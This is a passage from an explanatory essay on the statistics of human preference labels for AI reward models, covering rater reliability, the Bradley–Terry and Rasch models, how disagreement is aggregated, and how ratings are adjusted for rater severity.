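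The most doubtful assumption is that p is the same for every pair, since some choices are easier than others. Suppose instead that raters always make the same choice on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. They will agree with themselves on all of the first group and half of the second, which again makes 68%. But no model can be expected to score above 68% in this case, because nobody can predict a random choice. Mixtures of easy and hard pairs give ceilings between 68% and 80%, and a single retest can't show which ceiling is right.

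*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its reward model predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices, and describes this as approaching the retest consistency of 73.9%. But if p is the same for every pair, agreement of 73.9% implies that p is about 0.85. A perfect model would then score about 85%, roughly 12 points more than this one. The 73.9% figure is a ceiling only if participants were certain about some pairs and chose at random on all the others.

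### Models that copy the raters' errors

All these calculations also assume that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the raters'. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, show why this assumption matters. If 90% of the labels are right, a perfect model scores 90%. But a model that is right only 80% of the time can also score 90%, if it repeats every mistake in the labels and makes its own mistakes on another 10% of the items. A model that copied the labels exactly would be right 90% of the time but score 100%, above the apparent ceiling. They conclude that assuming independent errors is generally unsafe. Lam and Stork derived upper and lower bounds on a model's true error rate when the errors are related.

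Related errors are especially likely in reward models, because they learn from raters' choices. Suppose that in 20 of every 100 pairs, raters usually choose the longer answer but would prefer the shorter one on reflection. As before, each label matches the rater's usual choice 80% of the time. A model that has learned the raters' bias toward length and always picks their usual choice scores 80%. A model that always picks the answer they would prefer on reflection scores 80% on 80 of the pairs but only 20% on the other 20, or 68% overall. The worse model therefore scores 12 points higher.

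A retest wouldn't expose this, because the raters would still lean toward the same long answers three days later and their agreement would still be 68%. Using the majority of three labels would widen the gap in favor of the worse model from 12 points to about 16, because it removes random error and leaves the shared bias.

Even when raters share no bias, a majority vote improves the labels only if there is one right answer. If 60% of users really prefer A and 40% prefer B, a large panel will almost always vote for A. A model that picks A will then score close to 100% against the panel, even though 40% of users prefer B. For such cases, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the model against one rater at a time and averaging the scores, which estimates how often the model will agree with a randomly chosen person. They recommend the same when errors on obvious cases do more harm than errors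 on borderline ones.

When there is a fact to find, such as whether a patient has a tumor, they would test against that fact directly, for example with a biopsy. If nobody can check the fact and all errors are equally harmful, they find no method they can justify. A panel of three can even rank two models in the wrong order when a single rater would have ranked them correctly.

Resnick and colleagues also suggest rater equivalence, a more intuitive scale than percentage accuracy. It is the number of raters whose combined judgment is as good as the model's. In the example with independent errors, the 80% model is equivalent to one rater and the 90% model to about three.

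### Stable averages from unstable labels

A retest agreement of 68% seems hard to reconcile with the reliabilities of about 0.97 that *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports for human preferences. The researchers studied where a chat assistant should place an advertisement: before its answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Twelve raters compared these positions in pairs for 258 conversations, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once with it unmarked.

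Ai and colleagues then split the conversations at random into two halves, calculated how popular each position was in each half, and correlated the two sets of results. They did this 100 times and used the Spearman–Brown formula to correct for each half containing only half the data. The split-half reliability for overall preference was 0.975 with the sponsorship mark and 0.966 without it.

The two findings are compatible because the retest concerns single labels, while the split-half figure concerns averages over many. According to the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of about 58 labels has a reliability of 0.97 even if each label has a reliability of only 0.36. In *LLMAdBench*, each position took part in 774 comparisons with the mark and 774 without, so random error could largely cancel out. The correlation also covers only four positions, one of which, the front, was clearly unpopular,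 and a single outlier among four numbers can raise a correlation a great deal.

A company deciding where to put advertisements can rely on such averages, but the averages don't make individual labels more predictable. Ai and colleagues point out that their reliabilities are not an upper limit on model performance. The best model they tested, which they had trained on the raters' choices, had to choose between A, B and a tie. It matched single judgments only 51% of the time with the sponsorship mark and 56% without it.

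### Errors from several sources

Classical test theory combines all sources of error in a score into one term. Generalizability theory separately estimates how much scores vary because of the raters, the items and the occasions, which it calls facets. Lee Cronbach, who co-wrote the 1955 paper on construct validity, developed the theory with Goldine Gleser and others. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses the theory to compare human and AI scoring of a Chinese language exam.

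Each reliability check so far varies a different part of the measurement. The retest changed the occasion but kept the same rater and pair. The 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's raters compares different people on the same answers. The split-half test changed the conversations but kept the same twelve raters, all students or researchers at universities. If those twelve share an unusual dislike of advertisements at the top of an answer, that dislike appears in both halves and counts as true preference.

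Separating the facets also helps a developer decide how to spend a labeling budget. Suppose a company wants to rank several assistants by their average rating, and can afford 100 ratings of each. The assistants' true averages have a variance of 1. Which assistant does best also depends on the prompt, with a variance of 4, and on the rater's taste, with a variance of 1. Everything else, including the rater's mood that day, adds a variance of 4. (A rater who is equally harsh to every assistant makes no difference if the same raters judge them all.)

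If 100 raters each judge a different prompt, every source of error is averaged over 100 ratings, and the reliability is 1 / (1 + 9/100), or about 0.92. If one rater judges 100 prompts, the error from that rater's taste does not average out, and the reliability falls to 0.48. If 100 raters all judge the same prompt, the reliability is only 0.20, because the result depends on which assistant is better at that prompt. The Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.92 in all three cases because it uses only the number of ratings and assumes their errors are independent.

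Which facet needs more data can also depend on who is being measured. In earlier research cited in the exam study, automated essay scoring was about as reliable as human scoring for most schoolchildren, but struggling writers needed more tasks or more ratings for acceptably reliable scores.

### A reliability figure that described the test set

Developers increasingly use a language model as the judge, and some now report its reliability with statistics from classical test theory. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows what can go wrong. One of these statistics is KR-20, which Kuder and Richardson published in 1937. It measures internal consistency, meaning how far the items of a test rise and fall together:

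KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

K is the number of items. If answers that pass one item tend to pass the others, the total scores spread out and the coefficient rises.

Zhu assembled 210 short answers to 15 science questions, and each question had a checklist of ten facts. Each answer contained a random selection of these facts, so Zhu knew the right verdict on every item. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, judged which facts each answer contained and gave usable verdicts on 180 answers. It was wrong on 4.72% of the items in those answers, nearly always because it gave credit for a missing fact.

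KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free verdicts on the same answers, so a more accurate judge could not have raised it much. Both values look like poor reliability because Zhu had chosen the facts at random, and an answer that contained one fact was therefore only slightly more likely to contain another.

In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers varied in quality. The reliability coefficient, KR-20, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from true differences in quality, so it is low when the answers are about equally good, even if the judge is accurate.

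The near-perfect match between the two figures was partly luck. Independent errors at the judge's rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which made its verdicts look more consistent and raised the coefficient again. With only 13 questions left among the usable answers, the data can't rule out a difference of 0.05 in either direction. Whether or not the figures match, the judge's errors have no variance term of their own, because there was only one judge and one set of instructions.

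Zhu recommends calculating the same coefficient on known correct verdicts for comparison, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects an item. A developer without correct verdicts can reword the judge's instructions several times and measure how much its verdicts change. Zhu also criticizes another 2026 paper for treating a reliability below 0.7 as evidence that a model can't serve as a judge, because reliability also depends on the answers in the test.

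Reliability figures for human raters depend on the test set in the same way. The nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* correlated at 0.967. If they made errors of the same size on answers whose true scores had a tenth of the variance, the correlation would fall to about 0.75. Developers often need labels for answers that are this close in quality, because a good assistant's responses to the same prompt tend to be similar.

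## The Bradley–Terry model as a measurement scale

A reliability figure depends on which answers are in the test, but if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the difference between two answers' rewards stays the same whatever other answers raters compare them with. In the same way, the difference between two temperatures doesn't depend on what else a thermometer has measured. The model can be wrong, however, and its history helps to show what it assumes.

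### From handwriting samples to test questions

The psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. His *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the observation that people's judgments are inconsistent. The same sample of handwriting looks a little better on one occasion than on another, and a person comparing two samples picks whichever looks better at that moment. The better sample almost always wins when the two are far apart in quality, but these fluctuations often reverse the order when they are close. The proportion of wins therefore shows how far apart the samples are.

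In Thurstone's simplest version, the impressions that each sample makes follow a bell curve of the same width, and the two samples' fluctuations are independent. Then:

distance between A and B = √2 × z

Here z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to A's share of wins, and the unit of distance is the standard deviation of one sample's curve. If A wins 70% of the time, z is 0.52 and the distance is 0.74. Thurstone called the resulting scale "at best an artificial construct".

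Ralph Bradley came to the problem through taste tests, in which people compare foods two at a time because tasting many at once dulls their senses. The 1952 model that he published with Milton Terry gives each item a positive "worth" w:

P(A preferred to B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

The reward in a reward model is the logarithm of this worth. Bradley writes in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo apparently proposed the same model first, in 1929, for chess. Andrich notes in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978) that the model's probabilities differ from those of Thurstone's model by less than one percentage point once the units match.

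The Danish statistician Georg Rasch reached the formula from another direction, in a 1960 book on intelligence and attainment tests. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, summarizes the model. If a person has ability a and a question has easiness e, the probability of a correct answer is a × e / (1 + a × e). Now suppose someone answers two questions, i and j, and gets exactly one right. Rasch assumes that a person's answers to different questions are independent, so the two ways this can happen have the probabilities:

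P(i right, j wrong) = a × e_i / [(1 + a × e_i)(1 + a × e_j)]

P(j right, i wrong) = a × e_j / [(1 + a × e_i)(1 + a × e_j)]

Dividing the first by the sum of both gives:

P(i is the one they got right) = e_i / (e_i + e_j)

The person's ability cancels out, leaving the Bradley–Terry formula with easiness in place of worth. For example, suppose the two questions have easiness 3 and 1. Someone with ability 1 gets them right 75% and 50% of the time, and someone with ability 3 gets them right 90% and 75% of the time. But when either person gets only one right, it is the easier question 75% of the time.

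This means an examiner can compare two questions without knowing how able the test takers are. In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, Rasch turned this into a check on the model, in which an examiner splits the test takers into groups, by education for instance, and sees whether the ratio of the two questions' easiness is the same in each. *Deducing the Measurement Model* instead starts from Thurstone's requirement that a scale "must transcend the group measured" and derives Rasch's model from it.

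Andrich shows that when a rater compares two options, a generous mood makes both seem better than usual, so the mood cancels out. A rater's general severity also cancels, although it matters when raters mark answers one at a time. A liking for one kind of answer does not cancel, because it helps only one of the two. Andrich considered such likings less likely for the items of a psychological test, but they are to be expected with chat answers, where one may be blunt and the other tactful.

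### What the rewards mean

Since only differences between rewards affect the predictions, the zero point is arbitrary. Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. If a reward model gives a poem 8 and a recipe 3, this doesn't show that the poem is the better answer, because no rater compared the two. Best-of-N sampling avoids the problem because it compares only answers to one prompt, but an average reward can't show whether an assistant is better at poems or recipes.

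The unit is harder to interpret. A gap of 1 always means that the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time, but that could reflect a large difference in quality that raters judged carelessly or a small one that they judged carefully. In effect, the fitted gap is the difference in quality divided by the amount of noise in the choices. If raters hurry and the noise doubles, a gap of 2 shrinks to 1, and an answer that used to win 88% of the time wins only 73%, even though neither answer has changed.

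Rewards fitted to careful raters are therefore in different units from rewards fitted to careless ones. This also affects training, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drifting from the original language model. The trained assistant then changes less.

Noise can also vary from one answer to another. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagines three handwriting samples. Impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as those of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B equally often, but the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B. The Bradley–Terry model has no term for differences in noise between answers, so it would treat the two distances as equal. Comparing a joke with a plain answer could distort the scale in this way, because people may find the joke funny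 one day and tiresome the next.

### How data can contradict the model

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts how often A beats C. A share of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, and the model multiplies the odds:

7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, or 49 wins in 58 comparisons, which is about 84.5%

Each reward gap is about 0.85, and the two add up to 1.69. Thurstone's model, which uses normal distributions, predicts 85.3%, so switching to it would not fix the poor fit if A actually won only 75% of the time.

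Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, distinguishes failures of the formula from failures of the scale. If A beats C 75% of the time, some other curve might still link the distances to the choices. But if A beats C only 65% of the time, no such curve can work. The distance from A to C includes the distance from A to B, so A should beat C more often than it beats B. For these three answers, the possibilities are:

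| How often A beats C | What remains possible |
|---|---|
| About 84.5% | The Bradley–Terry model |
| Any other share above 70% | A single scale with a different curve |
| Between 50% and 70% | A ranking, but no single scale of distances |
| Below 50% | No consistent ranking, because the answers form a cycle |

Bradley gives an example in which the model passes such a test. People made 372 comparisons between four versions of a product. Version 2 beat version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, and the model predicted about 116. Across all the pairs compared, the measure of misfit was 2.02, close to the average of about 2 expected from chance alone if the model were true. The model also predicts that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62% of the time, although nobody compared them.

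In Bradley's long experience of food and consumer testing, the model usually fitted well. When it didn't, one product often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have influenced people's choices whenever that product was compared. Chat answers differ in many characteristics at once, so the model may not fit them as well.

Preference data often can't reveal a failure of the Bradley–Terry model, because the test needs many judgments of the same pairs and a typical dataset has only one or a few. The way developers collect comparisons can also hide inconsistency. OpenAI, for example, took its pairs from raters' rankings. A rater who ranks A above B and B above C has automatically ranked A above C, so these pairs can't form a cycle, even if the rater would have produced one by judging the pairs separately.

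Labels can pass the test and still not be valid, as the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter stresses. For example, the gaps could add up perfectly on a scale that measured only response length.

### Disagreement that disappears in the total

A pooled tally can't distinguish firm disagreement from indifference. If two equal groups have opposite strong preferences, the fitted gap between the options' scores is zero, as it would be if nobody had a preference. Thurstone saw this danger in 1927 and thought it safe to treat a group's impressions as one bell curve only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features.

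Pooling judges' choices can hide their disagreement, as a small taste test in Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper shows. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, each judging every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, while the second chose it in seven. In the pooled data, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons. The test statistic for a difference between diets was 1.07, which is below the average expected by chance, so an analyst with only the pooled data would conclude that the diets hardly mattered. But the statistic for disagreement between the judges was 8.50, and a value that high would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time. This percentage is approximate because there were so few comparisons.

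Collecting more pooled labels doesn't solve the problem. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that when raters belong to two groups with different rewards, no method can always recover the average of those rewards, even from unlimited comparisons. If both groups choose A over B 60% of the time, the average reward gap between A and B is 0.4. If one group chooses A 99.9% of the time and the other 20.1%, the pooled share is still 60%, but the average gap is about 2.8. As the first group approaches certainty, the average gap can grow without limit while the pooled share stays at 60%. A developer who records which rater gave each label, and has each rater judge several pairs, can at least look for the split, as Bradley and Terry did.

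### What a reward model ranks when raters disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) showed that fitted rewards rank answers by their average win rate against the alternatives when the data omit "hidden context" that affects choices, such as differences between raters. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, and can differ greatly from ranking answers by how much people value them on average. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation back to Zermelo.

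Ranking answers by their fitted Bradley–Terry rewards gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate, provided that raters compare all pairs equally often, data are unlimited, and each answer can receive any reward. If the model predicts fewer wins for an answer than it actually had, raising that answer's reward improves the fit. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the two orders match.

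Suppose someone asks for feedback on a short story. Answer A is blunt, B is tactful, and C is a clumsier version of B. Sixty percent of raters prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40% prefer B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (tactful) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (clumsy) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

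B gets the highest reward, about 0.31 more than A, so the reward model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A. In fact, 60% prefer A to B. If the developer removes C, A comes first, even though raters' preferences between A and B haven't changed, because B's reward is no longer raised by its easy wins over C, a clumsy imitation of B. If the Bradley–Terry model held, the other options couldn't affect the gap between A and B. It doesn't hold here because A beats B 60% of the time and B always beats C, yet A beats C only 60% of the time.

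Language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer, so real data could easily contain near-duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-duplicates can substantially change the rewards from the standard method, and propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others. They tested the weighted method on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the raters. Adding near-duplicates changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones.

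How the developer processes the labels also affects the result. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects replace split votes with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. The rewards then rank answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win. A wins both of its votes and comes first, so the winner changes even though the raters and the three answers are the same.

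Which response is better depends on how much the difference matters to each group. If blunt feedback would seriously hurt 40% of writers and the rest only slightly prefer it, B is better. If the majority badly need blunt feedback and the others could tolerate it, A is better. The choices don't measure this, because someone who always chooses A may like it a little more than B or a great deal more.

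### When any single reward can fit

According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), pooled preferences fit a single reward only if, for every three answers A, B and C, the log odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A sum to zero. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 84.5% of the time, the sum is 0.85 + 0.85 − 1.69, which is zero apart from rounding. If instead A beats B, B beats C and C beats A two-thirds of the time, each log odds is 0.69 and the sum is 2.08, so no single reward fits.

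Such a cycle can arise even when every rater is consistent. A third of them could rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. The best-fitting rewards are then all equal, so the reward model scores the three answers as equally good even though raters disagree about them.

A more powerful reward model doesn't remove the problem. Reward models score answers from an internal numerical summary of the text. If the summary is too coarse to distinguish A from C, both get the same reward and the model can't represent any preference between them. A finer summary separates them, but it also exposes cycles that no set of rewards can fit. Dong and colleagues measured both kinds of error on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot answers. As the summaries became more detailed, the error from missed preferences fell and the error from cycles rose.

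The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Cycles alone can't explain this, because the theory assumes that a finer summary keeps everything in the coarser one. The finer summary could therefore always reproduce the coarser one's rewards, so its best possible fit can't be worse. The method used to fit the rewards must have contributed. The more secure conclusion is that adding detail can't reduce the error below a minimum set by the cycles in the data.

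### The case for using the model anyway

A developer could accept all this and reply that a reward model only needs to rank answers sensibly, not measure a single preference that everyone shares. Ranking by average win rate has a clear meaning even when no reward fits the data. It favors answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which may suit an assistant with millions of users. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) also supports using the model for ranking, by defining a measure of simplicity and showing that, under plausible constraints, Bradley–Terry is the simplest way to rank items from paired comparisons.

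This is a good defense of the model, but a developer who accepts it can no longer claim that the rewards measure how much people value each answer. The rewards summarize how often answers win against a particular set of alternatives, so someone has to choose those alternatives carefully. Halpern and colleagues also report a classic criticism of the Borda count, that it can favor bland options over distinctive ones. The exact match between rewards and win rates also doesn't carry over to a real reward model, which is trained on a small fraction of the possible comparisons and has to predict the rest.

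The defense also covers only the order of the rewards. This is enough for best-of-N sampling, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps. In the formula that Halpern and colleagues give, ideal training multiplies the probability of B relative to A by exp(reward gap / drift penalty weight). With a penalty weight of 0.1, the gap of 0.31 in the feedback example would multiply the probability of the tactful answer relative to the blunt one by about 21, even though 60% of raters prefer the blunt one.

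## Separating response quality from rater severity

A rater's general severity cancels out when they compare two answers, but in many datasets raters score one answer at a time. An answer's average score then depends on both how good it is and who judged it. Examiners have the same problem with essays and use item response models to deal with it.

### From test questions to rating criteria

An item response model gives the probability of each response from a latent trait, such as ability, and the features of the item, such as a test question. Rasch's model describes each question by its easiness alone. The two-parameter model, which Allan Birnbaum published in 1968, adds a second feature:

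P(correct) = sigmoid(a × (ability − b))

Here b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which someone has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. If a is 0.5, someone whose ability is 1 above the difficulty answers correctly 62% of the time, and someone 1 below it 38% of the time. If a is 2, the figures are 88% and 12%, so the question separates the two people much better. If a is 1 for every question, the formula is Rasch's model on a logarithmic scale.

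*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the two-parameter model to score language models' answers against a list of criteria. The answers replace the test takers, their quality replaces ability, and the criteria replace the questions. A criterion has high discrimination if good answers nearly always meet it and poor ones rarely do. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) instead treats raters as the test takers and estimates each rater's ability to find the correct label. This approach suits factual questions better than preferences, which may have no correct label.

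These models assume local independence, which means that among answers of equal quality, meeting one criterion does not make an answer more likely to meet another. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) points out that if the models' assumptions hold, the estimates are comparable even when people responded to different items. The same property lets us compare answers that different raters judged.

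### Adding the rater

John Michael Linacre's many-facet Rasch model, from 1989, gives each rater a severity and allows scores with more than two levels:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − item difficulty − rater severity − threshold_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of a score of k − 1. The item is now a criterion, such as accuracy or coherence, and its difficulty measures how hard it is to score well on. The threshold measures how hard it is to move up from k − 1 to k. The parameters are all in logits (units of log odds), so a rater who is 1 logit harsher lowers an answer's scores as much as a 1-logit drop in quality would.

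Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 4 on one criterion with difficulty 0, and the thresholds are −2, 0 and 2. Answer A has quality 1 and answer B has quality 0. When a harsh rater with severity 1 judges A, the log odds of a 3 over a 2 are 1 − 0 − 1 − 0 = 0, so the two scores are equally likely. When a lenient rater with severity −1 judges B, the log odds are 0 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so a 3 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 2. Working out all four probabilities gives these average scores:

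| Answer | Harsh rater | Average rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (quality 1) | 2.50 | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| B (quality 0) | 2.02 | 2.50 | 2.98 |

Both raters think A is better. But if the harsh rater judges only A and the lenient rater judges only B, A averages 2.50 and B averages 2.98, so the raw scores wrongly rank B above A. The model can correct this if it can estimate the raters' severity from other answers they both judged. It then predicts the scores an average rater would give, which are 2.98 for A and 2.50 for B.

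Thomas Eckes's chapter *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009) gives a real example in which adjusting for rater severity reversed the order of two learners. Eighteen specialists graded essays by 307 learners of German, with two raters scoring each essay on three criteria. One learner averaged 4.33 from the two harshest raters, and another averaged 4.50 from two of the most lenient. The model estimated that a rater of average severity would have given them 4.84 and 4.12. This would have moved the first learner up from level 4 to level 5, the highest, and the second down from 5 to 4. The adjustment would have changed the level of 53 learners (17.3%). The raters were extensively trained, but the range of their severity was still about a third as wide as the range of the learners' proficiency.

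The two harshest raters gave the same level to 60% of the essays they shared, the second-highest rate among the 14 pairs, because they were harsh in the same way. One of them agreed with a lenient colleague on only 24% of essays, but the lenient rater gave the higher level whenever they disagreed, and their scores had a correlation of 0.66. They ranked the essays similarly, so the model could correct most of their disagreement.

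### Why raters must overlap

Suppose one team of raters judges only assistant 1's answers and another team judges only assistant 2's. Assistant 1 gets higher scores, either because it is better or because its raters are more lenient. The model fits both explanations equally well, because raising the quality of all of assistant 1's answers and the severity of all its raters by 1 logit leaves every predicted probability the same. *Subset connectedness*, a help page for Linacre's Winsteps software, calls such groups of data disconnected. Comparisons are still sound within each group but arbitrary between groups.

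Raters can be linked indirectly. If rater 1 shares some answers with rater 2, and rater 2 shares others with rater 3, the model can compare the severity of all three. In the German exam, one extra rater scored two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles to link them. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) recommends having every rater score one common set if most responses will get only a single rating. The estimates are still less precise than if two raters judged every response.

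Without any overlap between the two teams, the developer needs an assumption to separate answer quality from rater severity. If answers were assigned to the teams at random, the developer can reasonably assume that both teams' answers were equally good on average. This assumption makes no sense when each team judges a different assistant, because the developer is trying to find out whether the assistants are equally good. Winsteps therefore recommends starting the analysis while raters are still working, so that a few extra ratings can supply any missing overlap.

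### OpenAI's summaries after adjustment

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies the many-facet model to ratings from an early RLHF project. In 2020, OpenAI trained language models on people's comparisons of summaries, then had 15 trained raters score summaries of news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, including models with different training, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. Raters used seven-point scales for accuracy, coherence, coverage of the important information and overall quality. The dataset contains 6,312 ratings.

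At least two raters had scored 371 of the summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured agreement between raters with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. Two raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but the kappa values are low partly because raters gave so many 7s that much of their agreement could arise by chance.

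Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also tended to give scores in the middle of the scale. The analysis could detect this tendency because it used separate thresholds for each rater. A rater who avoids extreme scores has thresholds that are far apart, since they give scores at the ends of the scale only to very good or very bad summaries.

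T5, which was trained on human-written news summaries, had the highest raw average. Another model trained on such summaries came second, and a model trained with human feedback, the larger of two sizes, came third. An item response model without rater terms moved it up to second. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish added severity and thresholds for each rater, two models trained with human feedback, one of each size, ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. They explain that the larger one happened to be assigned severe raters, one of whom, Rater 10, also tended to avoid the ends of the scale.

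This conclusion depends on putting all 19 sources on one scale, which the analysis may not have done. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a joint model with a term for the source, but they could not estimate it, so they fitted a separate model to each source. Each model needs its own zero point, which analysts usually set by making the raters' average severity zero. Separate models can correct for differences in severity among one source's raters, but not between the raters of different sources. Suppose source A's raters are on average 1 logit harsher than the raters as a whole, and source B's are 1 logit more lenient. If each model sets its own raters' average to zero, A will look 1 logit worse than it is and B 1 logit better.

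OpenAI's study reduces this danger because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they took on. But this also makes Rater 10's severity a weaker explanation for the new ranking. If Rater 10 judged every source equally often, that severity lowered all the raw averages by similar amounts and can't explain why one model overtook the others. It could explain the change if Rater 10 judged an unusually large share of that model's summaries or was harsher toward that model than toward others. In the second case, the low scores might reflect Rater 10's sincere opinion of the summaries, which the adjustment would have removed as if it were bias.

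The scales may also differ in their units. As with Bradley–Terry rewards, one logit represents a smaller difference in quality when raters judge more consistently, so a one-logit gap may not represent the same difference in quality for two sources.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, faced a similar problem when they compared a scale based on people's ratings with one based on language models' ratings. They shifted one scale so that a question common to both had the same difficulty on each. This makes the zero points match if the question really is equally difficult for both groups.

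A simpler solution may have been available for the summaries. Winsteps describes a model with one term for a student's ability and another for his being male. The software can't determine how to divide his score between the two. A source term causes the same problem if each summary also has its own quality term, because each summary comes from only one source. If this is why the joint model failed, an analyst could fit all the summaries together without the source term, then average the estimated qualities for each source. Each rater would have a single severity, and quality would be measured from the same zero point for every source.

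The reanalysis is good evidence that raters differ in severity and in how they use a scale, but weaker evidence that the models trained with human feedback wrote the best summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their reanalysis a proof of concept.

### When the data do not fit

The many-facet model predicts an average score for every combination of answer, criterion and rater. Analysts check the model by subtracting the predicted score from each actual score, dividing the difference by the predicted standard deviation, and squaring the result. If the model holds, these squares average about 1 for each rater. A much higher average means the rater is erratic, and a much lower one means the rater is too predictable, perhaps because they give nearly everything a middling score. Analysts commonly accept averages from 0.7 to 1.3. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates AI answers to veterinary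 questions, found all its raters within this range before adjusting their ratings for severity.

Analysts disagree about what to do when the model fits poorly. Sachdeva and Boudol follow the Rasch tradition, in which analysts should treat poor fit as a sign of a problem with the items, the raters or the construct, rather than change the model to improve the fit. This is because Rasch models make comparisons stable. If one rater is harsher than another, the difference is the same number of logits for every answer. This is no longer true if raters differ in discrimination.

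Suppose raters either pass or fail each answer. Rater C has discrimination 1 and passes answers of quality 0 half the time. Rater D has discrimination 2 and passes answers of quality 0.5 half the time. If an answer has quality −1, C passes it 27% of the time and D only 5%. If an answer has quality 2, C passes it 88% of the time and D 95%. D is harsher on poor answers and more lenient on good ones, so neither rater is harsher in general.

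Sachdeva and Boudol found a poor fit when they had nine language models rate social media comments with a ten-question hate speech survey developed for human raters. Most questions have five responses, and each step toward the more hateful end should be harder to reach than the last. For the language models, the steps were out of order on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. The models still agreed with one another fairly well about violence (0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a check of agreement alone would have missed the problem. Sachdeva and Boudol recommend merging response options or revising the questions. The survey's creators had already cut the genocide question to two options because the original five had not worked for human raters.

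The opposite approach is to add parameters to describe how raters actually behave. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, argue that the standard model's assumption that all raters are equally consistent is often unrealistic. Their model lets raters differ in consistency (discrimination) and lets each rater favor or disfavor particular subjects. A rater's severity can also depend on how good the previous subject was, and their discrimination can change as they warm up or get tired. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, also find equal discrimination too restrictive for AI judges. They give a judge slightly different versions of the same instructions and let each version have its own discrimination and thresholds.

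The two camps sometimes use similar equations. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of language model and question, and 30 of the 90 differed significantly from zero. They used these terms to find questions that needed attention, while a flexible modeler would keep them to improve the estimates.

A more flexible model makes sense when raters differ in how careful they are. The Rasch model counts a careless rater's verdict as much as a careful one's, whereas a model with a discrimination parameter counts D's verdicts twice as much as C's. But the model estimates discrimination from how closely a rater's verdicts follow the quality implied by the whole panel's scores. It can therefore give less weight to a rater with unusual but consistent tastes, just as it does to an inattentive one. Extra parameters also need more data, and they nearly always improve the fit to the ratings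 used to estimate them, so a fairer test is whether they predict new ratings better.

A developer who is still collecting labels can use the simple model to find confusing questions and erratic raters, then fix the questions and talk to the raters. Someone analyzing an old dataset can't do this, so a flexible model may be the best option.

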